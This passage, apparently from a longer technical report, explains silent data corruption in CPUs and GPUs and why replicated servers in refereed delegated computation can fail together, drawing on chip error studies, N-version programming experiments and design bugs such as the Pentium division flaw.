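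Alibaba's error rates look much higher than Google's. When Wang and colleagues repeated tests that a processor had already failed, errors occurred anywhere from once in 100 minutes to hundreds of times a minute. In 51% of the combinations of test and processor, errors occurred more than once a minute, at least 73,000 times Google's median rate. This is probably mainly because Alibaba measured each processor on programs known to trigger its flaw, whereas Google ran many tests, a lot of which may not have triggered a given chip's flaw. Alibaba's researchers also preheated some of the processors, but the faults that needed the most heat tended to cause errors less often, even once the chip was hot enough.

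For a client, then, the error rate depends on the job as well as the chip.

If a graduate student rents a hundred single-processor computers for twelve hours, and one processor in a thousand causes SDC, the chance that at least one of the hundred is defective is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If all defective chips erred at Google's median rate, about one such job in a thousand would contain a wrong output. The average number of errors per job could be far higher because a few chips err very often, but most of the errors would probably fall in a small share of jobs.

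### Two large training runs

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, so even a rare error is likely to occur somewhere. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), the run had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, or about one every three hours. Lockwood notes in *Silent data corruption* that Meta reported six SDCs in the same period. That is about 1.4% of the interruptions, and one SDC per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

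Google's figures would predict about 19 wrong outputs in Meta's 54-day run, more than the six cases Meta reported. This assumes that one GPU in a thousand was defective, or about 16 in the run, and that each erred at the median rate of Google's accelerators. The two numbers are hard to compare, since Meta's GPUs were of a different make and Meta might have removed some defective ones before the run. Meta could also count only the SDCs it noticed, and a small error in one multiplication needn't interrupt training, so the six cases are better read as a minimum.

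Google reported SDC events "every week or two" for its first Gemini model. That would be four to eight events over 54 days, close to Meta's six. The similar rates are weak evidence of how reliable the two companies' chips are, because the event rate for a whole training run also depends on how many chips the run used and how the company looked for errors. Lockwood points out that Google did not explain exactly how it detected SDC, or whether it could detect errors in the less significant bits as well as large ones.

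## When do two servers return the same wrong answer?

A client that compares answers from two servers can detect an error when only one of them is wrong, but not when both return the same wrong answer. Matching errors are much more likely when the servers have a shared fault, which is a single cause that can make several servers wrong on the same input.

### Five levels of sharing

Replicas can have a core, a chip, a chip design, software or stored data in common:

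| What the replicas share | A fault that can affect both | A fault that affects only one |
|---|---|---|
| The same core | Any lasting defect in the core | A particle strike during one run |
| The same chip | A defect in a part that every core uses | A defect in a single core |
| The same chip design | A design bug | A manufacturing defect |
| The same software | A bug in a library or compiler | A design bug, if the chips differ in design |
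| The same stored data | A damaged input file | A software bug, if the programs differ |

Replicas on one core also share a chip and a chip design, but even processors from rival manufacturers can run the same numerical library and read the same file. If a client rents two identical machines from one cloud provider and gives both the same program and input, its replicas have separate chips but share everything in the last three rows. Replicas on two cores of one chip are even less independent, since about half of Alibaba's faulty processors had a flaw on every core.

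Extra copies of a component don't protect against a design fault, because every copy has the same fault and fails when an input triggers it (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). Hardware designers were slow to account for this. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, wrote that hardware designers had so far assumed that components share no design faults and fail mainly because each one degrades separately.

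Two machines running the same software do not always fail together. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely synchronised machines. The pairs survived 82% of software failures because many bugs appeared only in particular states of the operating system and programs, which the two machines did not reach together. Delegated computation loses much of this protection because a referee can compare two servers only if healthy machines pass through identical states. A bug that depends on the state of the computation will therefore affect both servers.

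If a faulty processor core writes a bad file, every server that later reads the file starts from the same wrong data, even though the error happened on only one machine.

Only some of these faults violate the one-honest-server assumption. A defective core or a design bug makes a server dishonest in the theorem's sense, but two servers that read a damaged file can both be honest, because they agree on the starting state, execute every step correctly and return the correct output for the damaged input. If a software bug is in a library included in the client's own program, a server that runs the program faithfully is honest, but a server whose compiler mistranslates the program is not. The client gets a wrong answer in all these cases, and if both servers share the fault, no dispute reveals the error.

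### Two errors on separate chips

Google's figures give a rough estimate for servers that share nothing. Suppose that one chip in 1,000 causes SDC, and that each of these chips makes one error per 1,220 hours, Google's median. The chance that a randomly chosen chip makes an error in a given hour is then

1/1,000 × 1/1,220 ≈ 8.2 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 8 in 10 million. The chance that two separate chips both make an error in that hour is the square of this, 6.7 × 10⁻¹³, or about 7 in 10 trillion. A company that ran a million such pairs around the clock would expect it to happen about once in 170 years. This counts any two errors, and to deceive a client that compares answers, they would also have to produce the same wrong bits.

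The median error rate understates how often the worst chips make errors. If one defective chip in a hundred made errors constantly and the rest made them at the median rate, the chance of two errors in the same hour would rise to about 1 in 9 billion. It could never exceed 1 in a million, because that is the chance that both chips are defective.

The size of the job makes a bigger difference. A job that takes 100 hours, or one hour on 100 chips per server, is about 100 times as likely to go wrong on each server and therefore about 10,000 times as likely to go wrong on both, which brings the chance to 7 in a billion. At the same rates, a training run as large as Llama 3's would contain more than a dozen errors. If a client delegated such a run to two providers and nobody corrected errors along the way, both results would almost certainly be wrong, and the one-honest-server assumption would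 fail without any shared fault. The two results would almost certainly differ, and the referee would settle the dispute by accepting a wrong output. Even if the servers settled each hour's work before starting on the next, there would still be about one chance in five that both made an error in the same hour at some point in the run.

Now suppose that every server uses a library with a bug that spoils one job in a million. For a client running a one-hour job on one chip in a single server, the bug is about as big a risk as a defective chip, and together they make the answer wrong about 1.8 times in a million. With a second server, the chance that both are wrong falls to 1 in a million, nearly all of it due to the bug. Adding a third server, or even a tenth, makes almost no difference. With two servers, the bug is about 1.5 million times as likely to make both wrong as a pair of separate chip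 errors. If the servers are bitwise deterministic, the bug also gives them identical wrong answers.

### When some inputs are harder than others

Replicas can also fail together without sharing a bug. The theory behind this comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. Its supporters hoped that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes.

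Eckhardt and Lee showed that working apart is not enough. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that get input x wrong. Littlewood and his co-authors call this the difficulty of x. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both programs fail on a particular x is θ(x)². Nobody knows in advance which inputs will come up, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Writing E for this average and μ for the average difficulty E[θ], the variance of θ is

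Var(θ) = E[(θ − μ)²] = E[θ²] − 2μE[θ] + μ² = E[θ²] − μ².

Rearranging gives their result:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = μ² + Var(θ).

The first term, μ², is the chance of a joint failure if failures are independent. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than they would if failures were independent. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to have failed too.

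The effect can be very large. In each of these cases, a single program fails on 1 input in 10,000:

| How difficulty varies | Both programs fail |
|---|---|
| Every input is equally difficult | 1 in 100 million |
| One input in 1,000 fails a tenth of the time, the rest never | 1 in 100,000 |
| One input in 10,000 always fails, the rest never | 1 in 10,000 |

In the middle row, the chance that both programs fail is 1/1,000 × (1/10)² = 1/100,000. Once the first program has failed, the second has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, compared with 1 in 10,000 if every input were equally difficult. With a third program, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million, instead of 1 in a trillion. The last row describes a bug that every program contains, so adding more programs doesn't help.

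Majority voting can also make errors more likely on very hard inputs. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, the majority of three randomly chosen programs is wrong 64.8% of the time, and larger groups are wrong even more often. Eckhardt and Lee also considered a less extreme case, in which single programs failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000 and no more than a tenth of the programs failed on any one input. A majority vote needed 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas the independence formula predicted five. They chose the spread of difficulty for illustration because hardly any data existed.

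The same reasoning puts a limit on how often defective chips can fail together. For chips, θ(x) is the share of all chips that get job x wrong. Leaving design bugs aside, it can't exceed the share that are defective, which is one in 1,000 in the estimate above. Even if all defective chips failed on exactly the same jobs, two randomly chosen chips would both be wrong in about 8 in 10 billion one-hour jobs. That is over a thousand times the rate for independent errors, but over a thousand times lower than the one-in-a-million rate for the library bug.

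This limit assumes that a defect in one server's chip doesn't make a defect in the other's more likely. Hiring both servers on the same platform weakens that assumption, because some platforms have more defective chips than others. The formula for inputs also applies to platforms. Google's 11 platforms average about 915 SDC-causing chips per million. If a client picked one of them at random and hired two servers on it, both would have a defective chip in about 1.07 cases per million, compared with 0.84 if it picked a platform separately for each server. This 27% increase is small compared with the effect of a design bug, which is in every chip of the design. A bad production batch would also have a larger effect than a shared platform. If one chip in ten in a batch had the same flaw, two servers with chips from that batch would both have the flaw one time in a hundred.

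Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A(x) and method B has θ_B(x), then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. Suppose each method fails a tenth of the time on one input in 1,000, but on different inputs. Then the two programs never fail together, whereas programs that failed independently occasionally would. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in one set of experimental data, but they describe that case as rather contrived and expect the correlation to be positive in practice.

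Mixing methods still helps on average. The square (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so 2E[θ_Aθ_B] can't exceed E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than all-A and all-B pairs do on average. But if B is much less reliable than A, an all-A pair may be better than a mixed one. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that the benefit is not guaranteed for majority votes among three programs, because cases can be constructed in which mixing methods makes the result worse.

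### Programs written apart that failed together

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to the same specification without communicating. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program passed 200 test inputs, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

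Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs per million. Programs failed together so often that the researchers rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that their failures were independent. Voting was still useful, since the average group of three failed on about 40 inputs per million, 18 times fewer than the average single program. If programs with that average failure rate had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on only about 1.5 inputs per million.

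Knight and Leveson add in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that many of the faults behind these joint failures seemed unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. The programs had in common the calculation that the input required. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student who had none.

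The critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote them as objecting that the experiment measured a casual classroom process, because the specification was only six pages long, each student worked alone, and 200 tests were too few. In the critics' own experiment at UCLA, teams of two wrote six programs to a 64-page specification. They removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

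Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200-input check, and that these programs failed less often than any UCLA programs with published failure rates. They had kept the specification short so that the programmers could choose their own methods, whereas the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms in detail. Their best point is that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail on the same inputs, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA papers did not report testing for such shared failures. A later NASA experiment, in which Kelly took part, did test for them, using 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

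Joseph also objected that the experiment counted a group of three as failing whenever two of its programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. This matters to a client comparing servers, because different answers would have revealed the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has failed too. They also had the votes recounted separately for each of the 241 yes-or-no values in the output, and the results did not change. Two programs that are both wrong about a yes-or-no value must agree with each other, so the recount suggests that the programs that failed together usually gave the same wrong answer to some part of the problem.

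Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small problem, and they claimed only that errors were not independent on that problem. It also tested human design mistakes, so it is more relevant to chip designs and libraries than to manufacturing defects.

Two studies in 2026 found the same pattern in programs written by AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200-input check. Of a million further inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different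 programming language often didn't help. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Most of the gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group of three on 419. But at the 95th percentile, a single program failed on 429 inputs and a group of three on 419, so voting did little about the mistake that many programs shared.

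*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from 12 language models on 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when a single model had written all five. Changing the wording of the request made very little difference. For a client that delegates a problem to AI, several copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for different models, and even different models often fail on the same tests.

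### Would two defective chips produce the same bits?

A client that compares two servers' answers misses chip errors in both only if the errors produce the same output. How likely that is depends on what hardware errors look like, and the most detailed evidence for GPUs comes from simulation. For *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates, including only two of its processing blocks to save time. In each simulation, they held one point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small programs, and compared the final memory with that of a fault-free run. The simulations took more than three million hours of simulator time and produced about 25,000 cases of SDC, with some 600 million wrong values.

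About half of the wrong values (50.7%) were zero. Only 1% were infinities or "not a number" (NaN) values, which software can easily check for. The remaining 48% were ordinary-looking numbers with some bits flipped. Fewer than 40% of these had just one flipped bit, whereas most of the errors on Alibaba's CPUs were single-bit.

The pattern of errors depended on where the fault was. Faults in the control circuits, which schedule the GPU's work, often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a block's output, mostly by leaving zeros. Faults in the arithmetic circuits usually corrupted fewer values and more often flipped bits. The wrong values also tended to appear at regular intervals in memory, such as every fourth or sixteenth position, because a GPU sends many calculations through the same circuits.

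Errors like these are more likely to match than random bit flips. If two separate faults corrupt the same value, and each leaves a zero half of the time, both wrong values will be zero about a quarter of the time. The zeros appeared because the memory contained zeros at the start and the faulty GPU never wrote its results. In a real job the memory might contain something else, but two servers that start from the same state would have the same leftover values, so their errors could still match.

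However, two faulty servers are much less likely to match on a whole output than on a single value. Two control faults would have to wipe out exactly the same results, and two arithmetic faults would have to flip the same bits in the same places. This would be likely if both chips had the same flaw at the same point in the circuit. Of the 6,925 possible faults that Tung and colleagues sampled for one program, 1,507 were in places the program could reach. Two faults chosen at random from those 1,507 would be identical about 0.07% of the time, and a full GPU has far more places for a fault. This is only a rough guide, because different faults can sometimes have the same effect.

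Tung and colleagues simulated one fault at a time and did not compare pairs of defective chips, so the chance of a match is an inference from their results. The simulated faults were also permanent, while many real defects appear only at certain temperatures or voltages, which makes an exact match less likely. In real chips, ByteDance's defective GPUs had different error patterns, but two of Alibaba's processors with the same design made similar errors in the same instruction. On balance, two manufacturing defects will rarely produce identical outputs when the output is large.

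If a job's output is only a yes or a no, any two wrong answers match, even if different errors caused them. A client that receives only a short answer should therefore also compare hashes of the servers' final states, as the referee in *Verde* does. Two servers that reached the same wrong answer through different errors would probably have different hashes.

### Running the job again on the same core

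When a job runs twice on one core, both runs are exposed to the same defect. Let *q* be the chance that a core that returned a wrong answer returns the same one when it runs the job again. For a one-hour job on a randomly chosen core, the chance of two matching wrong answers is about 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ × *q*, using the whole-chip rate as a rough estimate for one core. If *q* is one half, a matching second answer only halves the client's risk of accepting a wrong answer. Ignoring shared bugs, a matching answer from a separate chip reduces that risk by a factor of more than a million. A retry on the same core would need a *q* below about one in a million to do as well.

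The probability *q* that a retry repeats the same wrong answer is 1 for some defects. Facebook's core 59 got 1.1⁵³ wrong every time, so retries on it would always have agreed. *q* is close to zero for a particle strike and somewhere in between for defects that come and go. Vavelidou and colleagues found that repeating a whole program, as a retry does, is more likely to reproduce an error than repeating one instruction.

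A second run on the same core is less trustworthy than a run on another chip, even if the core doesn't repeat its mistake. A core that has made one error is almost certainly defective, and at Google's median rate it has a 1-in-1,220 chance of making another in the next hour, which is a thousand times the risk for a chip chosen at random.

If the two runs disagree, a third run on the same core may not show which answer is right. A core that gets a particular job wrong 90% of the time will produce a wrong majority in about 97% of three-run votes. The client is better off treating the disagreement as a sign of a defective chip and moving the job to another chip.

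Changing the input slightly before a retry sometimes avoids a fault. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight took inputs that had caused failures in the programs from the missile experiment, changed them slightly, and ran the programs again. The chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. This method can work for a control system that reads a sensor many times a second, because a slightly different reading is just as good. A client that needs the exact output for a particular input can use the method only if it can convert the new answer into the one it needs.

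## Which processor bugs are shared by every chip of a design?

Manufacturing defects differ from chip to chip, but a design bug is in every chip made to that design. *SiliFuzz* (Serebryany, Lifantsev and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a Google system for testing CPUs, similarly distinguishes an "electrical defect", which appears on only one or several chips, from a "logic bug", which belongs to a particular microarchitecture or stepping. A microarchitecture is a processor's internal design, and a stepping is a revision of it. Two processors sold under the same name can therefore have different design bugs if the manufacturer revised the design in between.

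Factory tests check whether a chip matches its design, so a chip that reproduces a mistake in that design passes. The best-known example of such a mistake is the division bug in Intel's Pentium.

### A lookup table with missing entries

Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, divided floating-point numbers faster than its predecessor, the 486. The 486 produced one binary digit of the answer per clock cycle. The Pentium produced two, using a base-4 method called SRT. Ken Shirriff, who studied the chip under a microscope, explains the method in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024).

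The divider starts with the number to be divided as the first remainder. At each step it chooses a digit of the answer, subtracts that digit times the divisor from the remainder, and multiplies the result by four. Unlike school long division, SRT doesn't need every digit to be exactly right. It allows negative digits (the choices are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2), so if one digit is slightly too large, a negative digit after it can correct it, much as 29 can be written as three tens minus one. Because each digit only has to be close, the divider can look it up in a table, using the first few bits of the divisor and the remainder.

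The Pentium's table has 2,048 entries. Many correspond to combinations that never occur, and Intel filled these with 0. But 16 entries next to this unused region also contained 0 when they should have contained 2. Shirriff found that 11 of these never matter and the other five cause wrong answers. Intel said in 1994 that a script had dropped five entries while copying the table into the chip. Shirriff argues that Intel's engineers made a mathematical mistake about where the region of 2s should end, because the missing entries follow exactly the line that such a mistake would produce. His explanation fits the silicon better, but on either account the factory built the chips as designed.

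The usual demonstration of the bug is 4,195,835 / 3,145,727:

| Processor | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.333820449136 |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.333739068902 |

The divider first scales both numbers to lie between 1 and 2, which gives about 1.000365 and 1.4999995. The first eight digits it chooses are valid: 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 0 and −2. They leave a remainder of about 3.943. The next digit should be 2. The divider would then subtract twice the divisor, which is almost exactly 3, and multiply the resulting 0.943 by four to get a new remainder of about 3.771. But this lookup hits one of the five missing entries and returns 0, so the divider subtracts nothing and multiplies 3.943 by four, which gives 15.771. The divider can only hold values from −8 to 8, so the number wraps around by 16 and becomes −0.229.

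The divider then continues correctly from the wrong remainder. The lost 16 makes the answer too small by 256/3,145,727, or about 0.00008. Multiplying the wrong answer by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 less than the number being divided.

### Why so few divisions fail

Only about one random division in 9 billion goes wrong, even though five of the 2,048 entries are missing. One reason is that the remainder can never exceed 8/3 of the divisor, and the missing entries lie right at that limit. In the example, the limit is just under 4, and the missing entry covers remainders from 3.875 to 4.

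The way the Pentium adds makes these entries even harder to reach. To save time, the divider keeps the remainder as two numbers, a sum and the carries it has not yet added in. It adds only their leading bits for the table lookup. Ignoring the other bits can make the remainder appear up to 1/8 smaller than it is, which moves the lookup to the entry below, where the digit is correct. According to Shirriff, a division reaches a missing entry only if the carries are unlucky several times in a row.

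The divisions that fail typically have a long run of ones in the binary form of the divisor. For example, 3,145,727 is "10" followed by twenty ones. Edelman (1996), who analysed the mathematics of the bug, warns against concluding that SRT division is too complicated to test. He mentions a testing program that focuses on the boundaries between regions of the table, where the missing entries were. Random tests would have needed billions of divisions to find them.

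### How Nicely found the bug

Intel's own testers found the bug in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected the design. That October Thomas Nicely, a professor of number theory, noticed errors in his work on the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Three different Pentium computers gave him the same kind of trouble with 1/824,633,702,441, while his older computers got it right. (This divisor also starts with "10" and a long run of ones, 23 of them.)

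If Nicely had compared the Pentiums only with one another, he would have had no reason to suspect the processor. A majority vote among the three Pentiums and one older machine would have rejected the older machine's answer, which was the only correct one.

Intel and IBM disagreed about how often the bug would cause errors. Intel calculated that a typical user would get one error every 27,000 years. IBM's estimate was one every 24 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*. At the rate for random numbers, one error in 9 billion divisions, Intel's figure corresponds to about 900 divisions a day and IBM's to 375 million. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December 1994, and a week later Intel offered to replace every flawed chip, at a cost of $475 million.

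The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000 because they make different assumptions about how many divisions people do and on which numbers. Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel. He thinks IBM contrived its analysis to hit the numbers that fail, and notes that IBM had a competing processor. He also points out that only Nicely seems to have noticed the bug in actual use. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the errors were in the ninth or tenth digit, where few people would have noticed them.

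Neither company's typical user is a good model for a delegated computation. A job with a trillion random divisions would contain about 110 wrong results, and they would be the same on every flawed Pentium. Deliberately chosen inputs are worse than random ones, because anyone who knows a pair of numbers that the chip divides incorrectly and can influence the input can make all the servers wrong whenever they like.

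### What happens when the referee has the same bug

Suppose that a client in 1994 delegates a program that divides 4,195,835 by 3,145,727. The servers and the referee run on either a flawed Pentium or a 486, which divides correctly:

| Server A | Server B | Referee | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium | Pentium | Either | Wrong, without a dispute |
| Pentium | 486 | Pentium | Wrong, and the referee rules against B |
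| Pentium | 486 | 486 | Right |
| 486 | 486 | Either | Right, without a dispute |

The second row is worse than the first in one respect, because server B gave the correct answer. The binary search works as intended and narrows the dispute to the division. The referee does the division on its own Pentium, gets 1.333739068902, sees that this matches server A's next state, and rules against B. If the servers had put down deposits, B would lose its deposit despite being correct.

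The one-honest-server assumption holds here, since B executed every step correctly, but the assumption that the referee can execute one step correctly fails. That second assumption is very safe with manufacturing defects, because the referee does so little computation that a defective chip would hardly ever spoil its work. It is not safe with a design bug. The Pentium gets only one random division in 9 billion wrong, but the referee has to perform the specific division on which the servers disagreed. If a Pentium's bug caused the disagreement, a referee running on another Pentium is certain to make the same mistake.

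The referee has only one step to run, so it can use a slow method. It could do the division in software using whole-number arithmetic, or run the step on processors of two different designs and refuse to rule if the results differ. Computer scientists also responded to the Pentium bug with programs that check a processor's answers as it works.

A referee also needs to know the correct result, and manuals can be wrong about it. *Unofficial GCN/RDNA ISA reference errata*, a list kept by the open-source graphics project Mesa, gives an example from AMD's GPUs. One instruction computes the distance between two numbers and adds a third. According to the manual for one design, it should return 5 for the inputs −5, 0 and 0, but the chips treat −5 as a large positive number and return 4,294,967,291. A referee that followed the manual would reject this result from every healthy chip of that design.

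### AMD's random zeros

Processor makers publish lists of errata, which are known ways a chip departs from its specification. Intel's 1995 list for the Pentium had 21, including the division bug. Many errata cause crashes or hangs instead of wrong results. For example, the Pentium's "F00F" bug, which became known in 1997, froze the processor until someone restarted it.

AMD's Zen 5 processors have a bug that silently gives a wrong result. Their RDSEED instruction should return a random number from a hardware source and set a flag to 1, or return 0 and set the flag to 0 if no random number is available. In October 2025, Gregory Price reported to Linux developers, in *Disable RDSEED on AMD Zen5 because of an error*, that over 10% of the calls that set the flag to 1 had returned 0. He reproduced the bug reliably by running two threads on each core, one constantly calling RDSEED and the other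 helping to fill and use about 90% of the memory.

AMD confirmed the bug that month in *RDSEED Failure on AMD "Zen 5" Processors*. The bug affects the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction, but not the 64-bit form. A truly random 32-bit number is zero about once in 4.3 billion calls, so a rate of 10% is about 430 million times too high. But a single zero is not proof of a failure, because zero is a valid random number. One of AMD's suggested workarounds is to treat every zero as a failure and try again.

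Comparing servers' results helps little with this bug. Two working servers should get different random numbers, so refereed delegation has to include random numbers in the input that everyone agrees on in advance. If the client generates that input on a Zen 5 machine and the bug returns a zero, every server can compute correctly from a number that was not random. The damage is similar to that of a corrupted input file, except that every machine of the design can produce it.

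### Wrong results in GPU designs

Documented cases are harder to find for GPUs. Mesa's list for two families of AMD graphics processors includes several hardware bugs. On one generation, a program that writes a value to memory and then reads it back from the same address can get an incorrect result unless it first waits for the write to finish. On the same generation, a jump instruction works incorrectly if it is at one particular offset in the program. Compilers avoid the second bug by adding instructions that do nothing, to shift the jump to another offset.

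These bugs are harmless if the compiler works around them. Two servers running code from an outdated compiler could still get the same wrong result, even though other software runs correctly on the same chips.

NVIDIA's notices also cover wrong results, but the chip isn't always the source of the error. *CUDA Toolkit 13.0 Update 3* contains a critical patch for cuBLAS, a matrix arithmetic library that could return incorrect results when another program was running on the GPU at the same time.

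Chip makers don't fully document how rounding works in the circuits that multiply matrices for AI. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites experiments showing that three generations of NVIDIA GPUs add up products with different precision: 24 bits on the V100, 25 on the A100 and 26 on the H100. These differences are part of the designs, not errata, so two generations can give different results when both work as intended. Without a published specification, an outsider can't easily tell such a difference from a bug. The shortage of documented errata for AI chips is therefore weak evidence that they have few design bugs.

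### Intel's Raptor Lake: one cause, different errors

Some problems fall between a design bug and a manufacturing defect. Early versions of Intel's 386 processor sometimes got 32-bit multiplications wrong at certain temperatures, voltages and clock speeds. Every chip shared the cause, a circuit layout with too little electrical margin, but only some chips failed. Intel tested the chips individually and sold the bad ones with the label "16 BIT S/W ONLY".

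In 2024 Intel found a similar mixture in its 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors, known as Raptor Lake. Thomas Hannaford of Intel explains in *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* that a circuit distributing the clock signal ages quickly at high voltage and temperature. As it ages, the timing of the clock signal shifts and the processor needs a higher minimum voltage to work properly. A chip that worked properly when new can then become unstable at its normal settings.

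Hannaford lists four causes of the excess stress. Some motherboards supplied more power than Intel recommended. The other three involved the processors' control code, which allowed high speeds at high temperatures, requested high voltages too often and for too long, and raised the voltage even when the processor was nearly idle.

Many chips had the same weakness, but each aged differently depending on its settings and use. A customer commenting on Hannaford's post reported testing the 24 cores of one processor separately. One core failed within 11 seconds with a badly wrong calculation, another repeatedly crashed the test, and the other 22 passed. This single account matches Intel's finding that the minimum voltage had risen on multiple cores of affected processors.

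RAD Game Tools, whose software decompresses data in many games, first told users that only a small fraction of these processors would fail. In August 2024 it changed this to a large subset (*Oodle Data Compression and IO*).

Two servers with aged Raptor Lake chips would probably not return identical wrong answers, but they might well fail on the same jobs. Fabian Giesen traced the failures in RAD's software to one instruction that the software used to write decompressed data to memory. Trifecta Tech Foundation's *zlib-rs in Firefox* reports that the foundation's decompression library used the same instruction and also triggered the fault, until Mozilla shipped a workaround in May 2026. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, jobs that depend on this instruction are more difficult than others for the whole generation of chips.

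### Repairing or changing a whole fleet at once

Intel had to replace the Pentiums because it couldn't correct them after sale. A processor carries out its more complicated operations using microcode, a layer of simple internal instructions, and the Pentium's microcode was fixed in the silicon. Starting with the Pentium Pro in 1995, Intel added a small memory for up to 60 replacement microinstructions, which the computer's firmware could load each time the machine started. Intel had wanted this memory for debugging, but after the division bug it realised it could also use the memory to repair chips that customers already had.

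An operator can now correct a design bug on thousands of servers by restarting them with new microcode, but the fix reaches machines at different times. AMD released new microcode for its main Zen 5 server processors on 28 October 2025, five days after first publishing its notice, while firmware for some embedded processors was not due until 26 December. In 2026 a developer on FreeBSD's code-review site pointed out that some vendors had still not distributed the fix and not all users install such updates. Two servers with identical chips may therefore behave differently, so a client who wants to know what its servers have in common should ask for the microcode version as well as the processor model.

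Fixes can also cause shared failures. Price and Petkov added a microcode version check for Zen 5 server chips to Linux, as part of a fix that switched off RDSEED on machines without the repair. In the Linux developers' discussion of the fix, a user reported that several people running CachyOS, a version of Linux, could no longer reach their graphical desktop. CachyOS had compiled its software specifically for Zen 5, and the compiler had treated RDSEED as available.

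Microcode was part of the original problem with Raptor Lake. Intel found that a microcode algorithm had been making incorrect voltage requests, so the same code was wearing out processors in many owners' machines. An update in August 2024 limited requests above 1.55 volts, and a later one reduced the voltage during light use. Intel described the August update as a preventive measure for processors that weren't yet unstable, and told owners of unstable ones to contact their computer's manufacturer or Intel's customer support.

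## How do shared libraries and compilers make replicas wrong together?

Microcode is the lowest layer of software in a processor, and several more layers run between it and the client's program. Replicas often share these layers too, sometimes even when their chips come from different manufacturers.

### From a program to a chip

People who write AI models rarely write instructions for the chip themselves. Their programs ask for operations such as multiplying two matrices, and other software turns each request into instructions:

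| Layer | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Offers ready-made operations to the programmer | PyTorch |
| Numerical library | Carries out common operations with code tuned to one kind of chip | NVIDIA's cuBLAS |
| Compiler | Translates the program into instructions, often merging operations | torch.compile, Triton, XLA |
| Driver | Loads the instructions onto the chip and manages its memory | NVIDIA's GPU driver |

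*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages of PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile. The first stage reads the Python program and records its operations as a graph. The second rearranges the graph so that it runs faster and writes new code for it, in C++ for CPUs or in the Triton language for GPUs. The third turns that code into machine instructions. All of this happens on the server while the program runs, so the client's program alone does not determine which instructions the chip executes.

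A few software packages are very widely used. For example, Amazon's cloud business and vLLM, a popular program for running language models, have both adopted torch.compile. Servers within one company can be even more alike. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded to complaints that Claude had got worse since its launch. He wrote, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that tens of thousands of identical servers ran exactly the same software and loaded the same model file. That is a good reason to doubt that some servers had begun to behave differently from the others, but it also means that a software bug or a corrupted model file would reach all of them.

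### A correct update that exposes bad chips

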